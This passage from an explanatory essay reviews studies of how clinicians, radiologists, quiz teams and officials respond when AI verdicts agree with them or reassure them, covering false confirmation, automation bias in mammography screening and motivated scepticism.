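### Wrong diagnoses that the AI supports

Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, using data from earlier medical studies. They diagnosed each case first alone, then with an AI's verdict, and then with an explanation as well, describing their reasoning aloud. They made 330 diagnoses. Over two thirds of all errors were false confirmations, in which the AI agreed with a physician's wrong diagnosis. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary of the study, almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it.

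The two-thirds figure measures what kinds of errors remained, not how many the AI caused, because the physicians had made each of these mistakes before they saw its verdict. The share also depends on how well they resolved disagreements with the AI. If they had resolved every one correctly, all the remaining errors would have followed agreement, even if the AI had done no harm.

Wies and colleagues counted errors in data from a dermatology study in which 109 doctors judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, then judged the same lesions again at least two weeks later with an AI's verdict and explanation. False confirmation made up 131 of the doctors' 413 final errors, or 32%, less than half the share in the ear-infection study. The table shows how often doctors changed their diagnosis in each situation. Its best 15 doctors were those more accurate than the AI, which was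 right 80.4% of the time, and its worst 20 were roughly the bottom quarter.

| Before the advice | All 109 doctors changed | Best 15 changed | Worst 20 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, AI right | 58 of 853 (7%) | 8 of 153 (5%) | 4 of 103 (4%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 64 of 146 (44%) | 12 of 26 (46%) | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Doctor wrong, AI right | 199 of 359 (55%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 52 of 104 (50%) |
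| Doctor wrong, AI wrong | 19 of 150 (13%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | 4 of 41 (10%) |

Overall, the doctors changed 8% of their diagnoses when the AI agreed and 52% when it disagreed. They corrected only 19 (13%) of the 150 wrong diagnoses that the AI supported. The AI's agreement did no harm if they would have corrected the same share on a second look without AI, but it prevented 26 corrections if they would have corrected 30%.

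Some of the changes probably had little to do with the AI. The doctors abandoned 7% of the correct diagnoses that it had supported, but they answered again after two weeks, and a doctor may see a borderline lesion differently by then whatever the AI's verdict is. The lay people in the symptom-checker experiment answered again straight after the recording and changed only about 1% of their supported answers.

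The explanations increased the doctors' confidence more than they improved how the doctors handled disagreements with the AI. The original study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), reported that confidence was about 12% higher with explanations than with the AI's verdict alone. But in the 359 cases where the doctor was initially wrong and the AI was right, the doctor's final diagnosis was still wrong 160 times with explanations, compared with 170 times without them.

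The lung cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, applied the same error grid to the harder question of whether immunotherapy would control a patient's cancer. Twenty oncologists made 200 assessments, first without AI and then with an AI's prediction and explanation. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. They followed 74.5% of the AI's correct suggestions, but lung cancer specialists also followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones, and the other oncologists followed 63.6%. These similar rates suggest that the doctors had little ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

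A specialist and a non-specialist assessed each patient separately. Without AI, their agreement scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With AI, the score rose to 0.48. Some of this increase came from better predictions, but two doctors who follow the same AI will also agree when it is wrong. A colleague's agreement is therefore weaker evidence if she has seen the same AI verdict.

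### When one of two AIs agrees

A reviewer who consults two AIs may find that only one agrees with her. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this situation in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players in nine teams. On jointly answered questions, each team first settled on an answer without AI. It then saw two AI systems' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. Even so, the teams' accuracy rose from 43% on their first answers to 82% on their final ones.

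When a team was wrong and correct help was available from an AI, the team failed to use it 3.9% of the time. But when one AI supported the team's wrong answer and another gave the right one, the failure rate was 64.5%. Gor and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias.

The 64.5% figure represents 20 of only 31 cases, so it is imprecise. Still, those 20 cases were about half of the 39 failures to use correct help among nearly 1,000 opportunities. Teams that had been confident in their wrong answer kept it in 17 of 21 cases, while unsure teams kept theirs in 3 of 10.

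Teams may also have kept these answers because the two AIs' disagreement made the right answer harder to recognise. In a rough check using the published counts, confident teams kept their wrong answer in about 12% of the 93 cases where the AIs disagreed and neither supported the team, compared with 81% of cases where one AI did. The support itself therefore seems to have mattered, although the researchers did not assign it at random and the questions may have differed in other ways.

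This does not prove that the teams were biased. When one AI agreed with a team, the team's answer had two votes against one, and answers with an AI's support were usually right. Teams had support from at least one AI for a right answer in 604 cases, and they kept that answer in 99.5% of them. Only 31 wrong answers had an AI's support, though this count excludes cases in which neither AI offered the right answer. Teams also gave up 11 of those 31 answers, so they were not simply following the majority.

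In one of the games, one AI gave the same answer as the team with 95% confidence, and a second AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the second because it cited the text of the question, and switched to that answer, which was right. This is a clear example of people checking an answer that an AI had supported, but the second AI's disagreement also gave them a reason to check.

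### Bias, deference or sound reasoning

Agreement effects have at least three possible explanations. People may favour what they already believe, defer to the machine, or weigh two opinions sensibly. All three can produce more changed answers after disagreement than after agreement, so the contrast between 45.7% and 1.2% in the symptom-checker experiment can't be used to distinguish between them.

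The lay people and the dermatologists each changed their answers in about half of their disagreements with the AI, so neither group consistently deferred to it or consistently dismissed it when it contradicted them. Some people may still have deferred while others dismissed the AI, or the same person may have done each on different cases.

Participants' confidence rose by almost a full point when the AI confirmed their diagnosis but barely fell when it contradicted them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that this points to confirmation bias as well as deference, because someone equally open to both verdicts would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gained after a confirmation.

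However, this argument does not account for people who switch diagnoses. Suppose a person thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely, B 25% and C 15%. She consults an AI that is right 70% of the time and equally likely to give either wrong answer. If the AI's diagnosis is A, she should become 87.5% sure of A. If it is B, she should switch to B and be 61% sure of it. Her confidence in her chosen diagnosis rises by 27.5 points after agreement but only about 1 point after disagreement, even though she weighed both verdicts correctly.

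The participants who switched did report about the same confidence as before, with an average rise of 0.24 points. Those who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points, which fits confirmation bias better. A person who is 80% sure of A, and divides the rest equally between B and C, should become 95% sure of A if the same AI agrees and 59% sure if it disagrees. She should keep her answer either way, but disagreement should lower her confidence more than agreement would raise it. The participants who kept their answers after a contradiction lost much less confidence than participants gained on average after confirmation.

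But the people who kept their answers were probably those who trusted the AI least, and low trust would explain a small loss of confidence without any bias. A fairer test would compare how much confidence each person loses when the AI contradicts them with how much they gain when it agrees, at similar levels of initial confidence.

An experiment with human partners distinguishes better between the explanations. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe work by Kappes and colleagues (2020) in which people bet on their own judgements and could adjust the bet after seeing a partner's judgement. They took account of the strength of the partner's opinion only when the partner agreed with them. Someone who deferred to the partner, or who weighed the evidence sensibly, would do so whether or not the partner agreed. This supports confirmation bias as the explanation, though people may treat an AI differently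 from a human partner.

The dermatology data also suggest that doctors do not simply defer to the AI. The AI was right in 359 of the 505 disagreements, or 71%, but the doctors adopted its verdict in only 263. Their final accuracy was 73%, and they would have reached 80% by following the AI every time. As a group, they gave its contrary verdicts too little weight. Confirmation bias could explain this, but so could commitment bias, the tendency to stick to a decision already made. In the ear-infection study, Rosenbacke found signs of commitment bias in doctors who clung to a wrong first diagnosis, and of confirmation bias in doctors who sought no further information after the AI had confirmed one. Doctors who did not know how accurate the AI was could also have had good reasons to keep their diagnoses.

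When the AI agrees with a reviewer's diagnosis, the three explanations are much harder to separate, because a biased reviewer, a deferential one and a sensible one would all usually keep the diagnosis. Measures of scrutiny, such as the eye tracking by Chanda and colleagues, help only a little, since all three might also check less.

An experiment could separate these explanations by telling some reviewers that the AI tends to make the same mistakes they do. Reviewers who were weighing the evidence sensibly should then check more carefully when the AI agrees with them. Those who were deferring to the AI, or who welcomed any support for their own view, would have less reason to change. None of the experiments described here did this.

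### What expertise changes

Experts should be better able than lay people to reject a wrong AI verdict, but they may also be more attached to their own. Bashkirova and Krpan's results suggest such an attachment. Rosbach and colleagues report that psychologists who rated their own expertise more highly were more sceptical of AI suggestions that contradicted their own judgement.

In the dermatology data, by contrast, measured skill made little difference to how often doctors changed their answers when the AI disagreed. The best doctors changed 49% of these answers and the worst changed 45%. Yet the best doctors were right in 26 of the 39 cases where they disagreed with the AI, while the worst were right in only 24 of 128. If doctors had adjusted their reliance on the AI to their own ability, the best would have changed their answers much less often.

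With the AI, the worst doctors made 99 errors instead of 145, while the best made 38 instead of 26. Some of the decline among the best may be chance, since people picked for a high score in one round tend to score lower in the next. Wies and colleagues also point out that a doctor's relative performance is not easy to see in a clinic. A doctor who doesn't know she is better than the AI can't be expected to overrule it more often than her colleagues do.

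The other studies don't show a consistent advantage for experts either. Lung cancer specialists followed the AI's incorrect suggestions more often than other oncologists did, by nearly nine percentage points. But each group made only 100 assessments, and the AI was wrong in only some of them, so the gap may come from a handful of cases. Gor and colleagues suggest that stronger quiz teams were especially likely to keep a wrong answer that an AI supported, because their skill made them overconfident. This is plausible, but nine teams and 31 such cases are too few to establish it.

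Confidence may matter more than skill here. Bashkirova and Krpan measured how expert people thought they were, which is closer to confidence than to accuracy. The quiz teams kept supported wrong answers mostly when they had been confident.

In the dermatology data, expertise reduced false confirmation only because better doctors made fewer mistakes for the AI to confirm. The best doctors and the AI were both wrong in 6% of cases, compared with 15% for the worst doctors and the AI. The best doctors were no better at correcting a mistake they shared with the AI. They kept 12 of 13 such diagnoses, and the worst doctors kept 37 of 41.

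## Reassuring verdicts in medical screening

Screening programmes examine people without symptoms. In Germany, radiologists find breast cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women they screen. An AI that reads such scans well will label most of them "normal", so a radiologist who checks less after a "normal" verdict will check less on most scans.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning system, which means acting when there is an alarm, from reliance on it, which means standing down when there is none. "Reliance" usually covers following any verdict, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for Meyer's narrower sense. A driver who brakes at every collision warning is complying, while one who stops watching the road because the warning is quiet is relying on silence.

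Trust in a system's alarms and trust in its silence can fail separately because they depend on different errors. False alarms give people a reason to ignore alarms, and missed hazards give them a reason to distrust silence. People also discover these errors at different speeds. A radiologist who investigates a false alarm soon learns that it was false, but she may not learn for years, if ever, about a cancer that she and the software both missed.

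Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have breast cancer. Software marks 54 of these cancers and leaves the other six mammograms unmarked, but it also marks 73% of the healthy women's mammograms. These figures are close to those for a product from the early 2000s. A woman whose mammogram is marked then has a 0.74% chance of cancer, barely above the average of 0.6%. If her mammogram is unmarked, the chance is 0.22%. Someone reading the mammograms would have good reason to disregard the software's marks but still be reassured when there are none.

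Researchers do not agree on names for the two failures. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) uses "automation bias" for accepting false alarms uncritically and "automation complacency" for accepting false reassurance uncritically. Many other researchers use "automation bias" for both.

### Early computer-aided mammography

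Computer-aided detection (CAD), which breast screening used before modern AI, marked suspicious areas of a mammogram. Its designers intended it to keep readers from overlooking something, not to help them interpret what they had seen. A mammogram without marks was therefore not supposed to mean that the woman was healthy, but there is evidence that readers took it that way.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, followed up a British trial of 50 readers. The CAD software had missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how people respond to its misses. The researchers gave 20 of the readers a new set of 60 cases with CAD output. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of them, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong places. The readers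 had got used to the software in the earlier trial, when it missed about 30% of cancers, and the researchers tried to hide how much worse it did on the new set.

On average, the readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, and they did especially badly on cancers that the software had not marked correctly. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers showed them to 19 other readers, who worked without CAD. They found significantly more of the cancers, and the gap was widest where the software had failed. According to the summary in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, readers with CAD identified 21% of the cancers it had missed, compared with 46% for readers without it.

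Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But the group with CAD included 12 radiologists, and the group without it included six. The original trial treated radiologists as more qualified than the other readers, so differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain why the group with CAD did worse.

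The readers also had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the CAD output. If they did so, they may still have used the absence of a CAD mark afterwards. A reader who had examined a film properly might notice a faint shadow, see that the software had not marked it, and dismiss it as harmless.

In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), who included some of the same researchers, reanalysed the original trial, in which all 50 readers had read every case both with and without CAD. The trial had found no significant average effect, but the reanalysis found two opposite effects within that average. For the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases, CAD raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 32 more correct readings out of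 1,980. For the six best readers, it lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about 13 fewer correct readings out of 90.

The software had marked most of the easier cancers correctly and failed on most of the harder ones, so the best readers' losses fit the idea that they took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was no cancer. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data. They also identified the best readers from their results without CAD, so some of these readers may have done worse with CAD only because chance had raised their results without it. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to how many cancers they found.

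### The PRAIM study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides much larger numbers for a modern AI. Its observational study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 in Germany's breast-screening programme, whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In this programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for further tests.

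A commercial AI called Vara analysed every scan, but radiologists saw its verdict only if they used a particular viewer. They could choose for each scan whether to use that viewer. The researchers placed a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers submitted a report from it. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079. For 152,970 women in the AI group, only one of the two readers had used the viewer.

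Vara has two models, one for reassurance and one for alarms. The first is tuned to miss as few cancers as possible. It tagged the least suspicious 59% of scans in the AI group as "normal", and readers saw the tag in their worklist before they opened the scan. The second is tuned to raise few false alarms, and it flagged the most suspicious 1.5%. The remaining scans carried no verdict because neither model classified them with enough confidence. Unlike CAD, Vara explicitly tagged scans as normal, so the lack of a tag did not mean that a scan was clear.

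A reader first had to read a suspicious scan without help. If she called it clear, the alarm, which the researchers call a safety net, showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to accept or reject the suggestion. She therefore had to form her own judgement before learning what the AI had found, although knowing that the safety net existed might have encouraged a quicker first look.

In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net. Readers called 2,233 of these clear and saw the alert. They accepted it in 1,077 cases, or 48%, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, though the second reader might have flagged some of them.

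After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.7, and recalls did not increase. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the safety net could account for most of the increase in detection. Sixty-one of the 204 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that might never have become dangerous.

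Readers often complied with a safety-net alert even when it contradicted a judgement they had just made. Whether they complied often enough is less clear, because they rejected 1,156 alerts and some of the women concerned may have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues planned to look for such cases after two to three years of follow-up.

### What the reading times show

Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged "normal", 30 seconds on scans with no verdict and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. They may have relaxed their scrutiny after a reassuring verdict, but the times alone do not show this. The AI tags scans "normal" when little on them looks suspicious, and radiologists would probably read many of these quickly even without the tag. The researchers could not check this because they were unable to record reading times in the control group.

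The software's layout may also have affected reading times. The viewer had a tab that presented the tagged scans one after another, which could save time even if readers examined each scan as carefully as before. By contrast, a reader who received an alert had already read the scan once and then had to look again and decide whether to change her mind, so some of the 99 seconds reflects a second reading and a disagreement with the AI.

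It is also reasonable for radiologists to read scans somewhat faster when the AI has tagged them as normal. Across both groups, radiologists found 0.17 cancers per 1,000 scans that the AI judged normal and 14.2 per 1,000 of the others, a rate more than 80 times as high. It is hard to tell whether they still spend enough time on the tagged scans.

A proper baseline would be how long radiologists spend on low-risk scans when they cannot see the AI's score. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, report times for 438,484 readings without AI in Norway's screening programme. The median was 25 seconds, between the German figures for tagged scans and for scans with no verdict. But they did not break the times down by AI score, so their figures do not show how long unaided readers spend on low-risk scans.

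Experiments in which the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI come closer to answering the question. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Average reading time barely differed, at 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 with it. However, according to the summary *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, radiologists using AI read scans faster when it rated them low-risk and slower when it rated them medium-high. The scans were the same in both conditions, so the low-risk scans being easier to read can't explain this change.

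An earlier experiment with three-dimensional mammograms, *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* (2021), found a similar pattern. AI cut the reading time from 41 to 36 seconds on average, or 11%, and by about 30% for the scans with the lowest scores. In Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) found that AI saved radiologists 18 seconds per mammogram when the woman had no cancer and 11 seconds when she did. The Singapore result is weaker evidence about reassurance because it sorts the scans by the true diagnosis rather than the AI's verdict.

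Reassuring verdicts seem to make radiologists read faster. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says a low score "likely reassured radiologists" and helped them move more quickly through clearly normal cases.

The eye tracking shows that the radiologists also searched less widely with AI. Their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the lesions for a second longer. But reassurance may not explain this narrower search. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reproduces two examples from the study. On a healthy woman's scan that the AI rated low-risk, one radiologist's coverage fell from 12.3% to 9.2%. On a scan with cancer that the AI rated very high-risk, coverage fell from 8.5% to 6.3%. Both fell by about a quarter. Two scans are weak evidence, but they are consistent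 with radiologists searching less widely whenever they have AI help.

The radiologists in this study became more accurate with AI overall, and how often they missed a cancer because they never looked at it did not change significantly. However, the study could hardly have detected harm from false reassurance, because a good AI rates very few cancers as low-risk. When researchers ran Vara on Norwegian scans, less than 2% of the cancers that radiologists had detected were among the 70% of scans with the lowest scores. Gommers and colleagues used a different AI, but at that rate their 75 cancers would have included only about one with a falsely reassuring score.

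### Cancers in scans that the AI judged normal

PRAIM was large enough to include some of these rare cases. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans that the AI judged normal. In the control group, where neither reader submitted a report from the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans. The rates in the table are calculated from the published counts and are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

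| Scans that the AI judged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 scans | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in these scans. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36. The tag may have led them to miss the other 16, but with numbers this small, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in 20.

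The comparison is harder to interpret because radiologists could choose which viewer to use. Some read all the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then read the rest in their usual software, which often had better tools for examining suspicious areas and made the consensus conference easier. The researchers had not expected this, and they changed their main analysis to adjust for each pair of readers and for whether the AI had judged the scan normal. The crude rates deal with part of the problem by comparing only scans that the AI judged normal. But the two groups still had different mixes of readers and sites, and a radiologist who saw something worrying on a tagged scan may also have switched software before submitting her report. If her colleague did not use the AI viewer either, any cancer would then have counted towards the control group.

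The first two rows of the table also count against the idea that the tag simply made radiologists less careful. Less careful radiologists should send fewer tagged scans to a consensus conference, but the AI group sent about as many as the control group and recalled slightly more of the women. Eisemann and colleagues had suggested that the tag might reduce needless recalls by exploiting automation bias, but these crude figures show no sign of that. Radiologists in the AI group may have raised doubts about the wrong scans, or their tagged scans may have contained fewer cancers.

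Even if the tag caused 16 missed cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 found after accepted alerts. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study.

Norwegian data provide a baseline from readers who had no AI. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version of Vara on scans that two radiologists had read between 2004 and 2021. In the half of the scans that Vara scored lowest, the radiologists had found 21 cancers, or 0.04 per 1,000. In the lowest-scoring 70%, they had found 107, or 0.15 per 1,000.

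Vara was set to tag about 60% of scans in PRAIM, which is between these two cut-offs. The AI group's rate of 0.13 is within the Norwegian range, while the control group's 0.23 is above it. This suggests that the gap in PRAIM may be due more to an unusually high rate in the control group than to careless reading in the AI group. But the comparison is loose because the countries, periods and software versions differ.

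Hovda and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. The 70% of scans with the lowest scores included 625 of them, nearly six for every cancer that radiologists had found in these scans. These radiologists had seen no reassuring AI verdicts, and some of the cancers may not have been visible at screening. A cancer diagnosed after a "normal" tag is therefore not in itself evidence that the tag caused anyone to miss it.

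The Norwegian scores also suggest which cancers radiologists might miss after a reassuring verdict. Of the 107 cancers that radiologists found among the low-scoring scans, 40 were given a score of 1 (negative or benign) by one radiologist and 2 (probably benign) by the other. These scans went to a consensus meeting only because one reader had a mild doubt. If a "normal" tag had persuaded that reader to drop it, nobody would have discussed the scan. In another 12 cases, both radiologists gave a score of 3 or higher, so a tag would have been less likely to change the outcome.

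The best evidence on interval cancers comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial included 105,915 women and that the rate of invasive interval cancers was 16% lower with AI. Reassuring verdicts are therefore unlikely to have done great harm overall. But the 16% is a net reduction, so cancers found through the AI's alarms could have outnumbered others that readers missed after a low score. The trial also used the score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a scan, so it did not test the effect of reassurance alone.

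### False reassurance compared with false alarms

False reassurance is rare in practice, so some researchers create it in experiments. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read 90 chest X-rays and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists read the X-rays once without AI and then three times with what they believed were different AI systems. The researchers had chosen the verdicts themselves, making them falsely "normal" for four patients and falsely "abnormal" for eight. The table shows the radiologists' error rates on those 12 X-rays, giving a range across the three readings with AI.

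| Wrong verdict | Errors without AI | Errors with AI | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal", but the patient had cancer | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% | 18–30 |
| "Abnormal", but the patient was healthy | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% | 29–35 |

False alarms raised the error rate by slightly more percentage points than false reassurance did. But false reassurance multiplied errors by 8 to 12, while false alarms less than doubled them. Radiologists had found the four cancers easy to see without AI, so reassurance led them to miss cancers they would normally catch. The eight healthy X-rays were so confusing that radiologists got about half of them wrong even without AI.

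The results on false reassurance come from only 20 readings of the falsely "normal" X-rays in each condition, because the analysis included only five radiologists. Half the patients in the study also had cancer, an unusually high share that would have given the radiologists more reason than usual to doubt a "normal" verdict.

The three readings with AI differed in how the researchers presented the verdict. Misses were least common, at 20.7%, when the system drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal. The X-rays it wrongly called normal had no box, so the boxes could not have directly helped radiologists find those cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. But the reading with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had already read the same X-rays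 three times.

In screening, the balance of harm also depends on how many people are healthy. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have lung cancer, and an AI detects 87% of cancers and correctly clears 89% of healthy patients. It will falsely reassure about one patient with cancer and raise false alarms for about 109 healthy patients. If the radiologists' errors increase as much as in the experiment, they will order roughly 100 extra needless CT scans for every extra cancer they miss. This estimate is rough because most healthy X-rays are less confusing than the eight in the study. Even so, false alarms could affect many more patients, although false reassurance does more harm to each patient it affects.

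Treating the absence of an AI mark as a sign that a film is healthy can also both help and harm the same reader. In the small eye-tracking study by Matsumoto and colleagues, the radiologist who missed more nodules when the simulated AI had not marked them also became much better at clearing healthy films. Of the 48 healthy films the AI left unmarked, this reader correctly cleared 31 without AI and 47 with it. The other two radiologists cleared fewer of the healthy films with AI than without it. Whether a reader benefits from trusting unmarked films depends on how often those films are healthy, which is far more often in real screening than in this experiment.

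Whether people accept an AI's verdict may depend on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. Reverberi and colleagues asked 21 endoscopists to judge growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, first without an AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. The endoscopists mainly had to decide whether each growth was an adenoma, which can turn into cancer, so "non-adenoma" was the more reassuring verdict. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong advice multiplied them by 0.54. Average accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2% with the AI.

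The more experienced endoscopists were worse at resisting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, their odds of a correct diagnosis fell to 0.45 times the previous level, compared with 0.63 times for the less experienced group. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to caution, because the experts were more willing to accept a false "adenoma" verdict. Wrongly calling a growth an adenoma may lead to an unnecessary removal, but wrongly dismissing one may allow it to become cancer. An expert who accepts doubtful alarms more readily than doubtful reassurance may be weighing these risks sensibly, even though she makes more errors.

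The endoscopists also considered how confident the AI seemed. When they had disagreed with it in the first session, they adopted its diagnosis in 89% of cases where they thought its confidence was very high and 28% where they thought it was very low. The system did not state its confidence, but the endoscopists inferred doubt when its diagnosis changed from one moment of the video to the next or was replaced by a message that it had no prediction. Readers in PRAIM could not infer doubt from the "normal" tag, because a scan that barely qualified for it carried the same tag as one that the AI rated far less suspicious.

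## Verdicts that fit a reviewer's wishes or stereotypes

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. People who got bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of the experiment.

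In another of their experiments, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards, one at a time, that contained unflattering information about him. According to an account quoted in Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards, looking for something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

### Two standards of proof

This pattern is called motivated scepticism. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich suggested that it arises because people in effect ask whether they may believe a welcome conclusion, but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. They accept the welcome conclusion on a little supporting evidence, which can be found for almost anything, and reject the unwelcome one if they find a single plausible objection. They therefore stop searching early when the first evidence favours what they want, and continue when it doesn't.

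A programmer who wants to go home may accept a coding agent's report that all tests pass with little checking. If the agent reports a serious fault instead, he may run the tests again in case it was a fluke. A wish could therefore reduce scrutiny even when the reviewer has no prior opinion about the code for the verdict to confirm.

In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Kunda argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. An AI's verdict could serve as that justification. A manager who wants to reject an applicant may find the decision easier to defend with a low grade from a scoring system than with a hunch.

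The saliva test doesn't show that wishes alone caused the extra checking. Most people presumably expected to be healthy, so the bad news was surprising as well as unwelcome. If one person in 20 has the deficiency and the test is wrong 10% of the time, about 0.6% of good results and 68% of bad ones are wrong. Even someone indifferent to the result would have good reason to repeat the test only after bad news, which is consistent with the defence of uneven scrutiny.

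The waiting times are also ambiguous, because only people who hoped the strip would turn green had a reason to keep watching in case it still changed. Repeating the test is a clearer sign of scrutiny.

### Judging evidence for and against an opinion

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied strong opinions rather than hopes about a test result. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each considered one supposed study that backed their view and one that contradicted it. Both sides found the results and methods of the supporting study more convincing. Lord and colleagues proposed that people accept confirming evidence at face value and examine contrary evidence critically.

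Later research supported the finding of uneven ratings more firmly than the claim that mixed evidence polarises people. In four follow-up studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that people's ratings of essays on two controversial issues depended substantially on their existing views. But *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper, concluded that people rarely move from a moderate position to a more extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Some apparent polarisation came from people who started neutral and formed a moderate opinion.

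Ratings measure how convincing people found a study, not how hard they examined it. Edwards and Smith (1996) measured scrutiny more directly and found that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs. This is good evidence of uneven effort, though people may have used the extra time to find objections rather than to judge the argument fairly. The study also looked at what people believed, which may differ from what they wanted to be true.

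### Officials and stereotypes

Public officials may also follow an AI more readily when its verdict fits a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. In their first study, in the Netherlands, participants saw either an algorithm's or a human expert's prediction of a teacher's performance, and the prediction conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, since participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert.

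The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference, so the effect was not specific to AI.

A third study, with civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities used an algorithm with discriminatory results. The scandal may have made the civil servants more careful about algorithms and ethnicity. Alternatively, the effect in the second study may have been a chance result, or it may not apply to officials.

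*Just like I thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, cites this research as a sign that officials may not be prone to automation bias. However, comparing an algorithm with a human expert can reveal only whether people defer more to the algorithm, so it would miss a tendency to follow both too readily.

The result for minority teachers is also hard to interpret without knowing what participants would have decided on their own. Some may have judged the minority teacher harshly whatever the prediction was. This would still be discrimination, but when the prediction was also harsh, they would appear to be following it even though it had not influenced them.

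### Police officers and professional judgement

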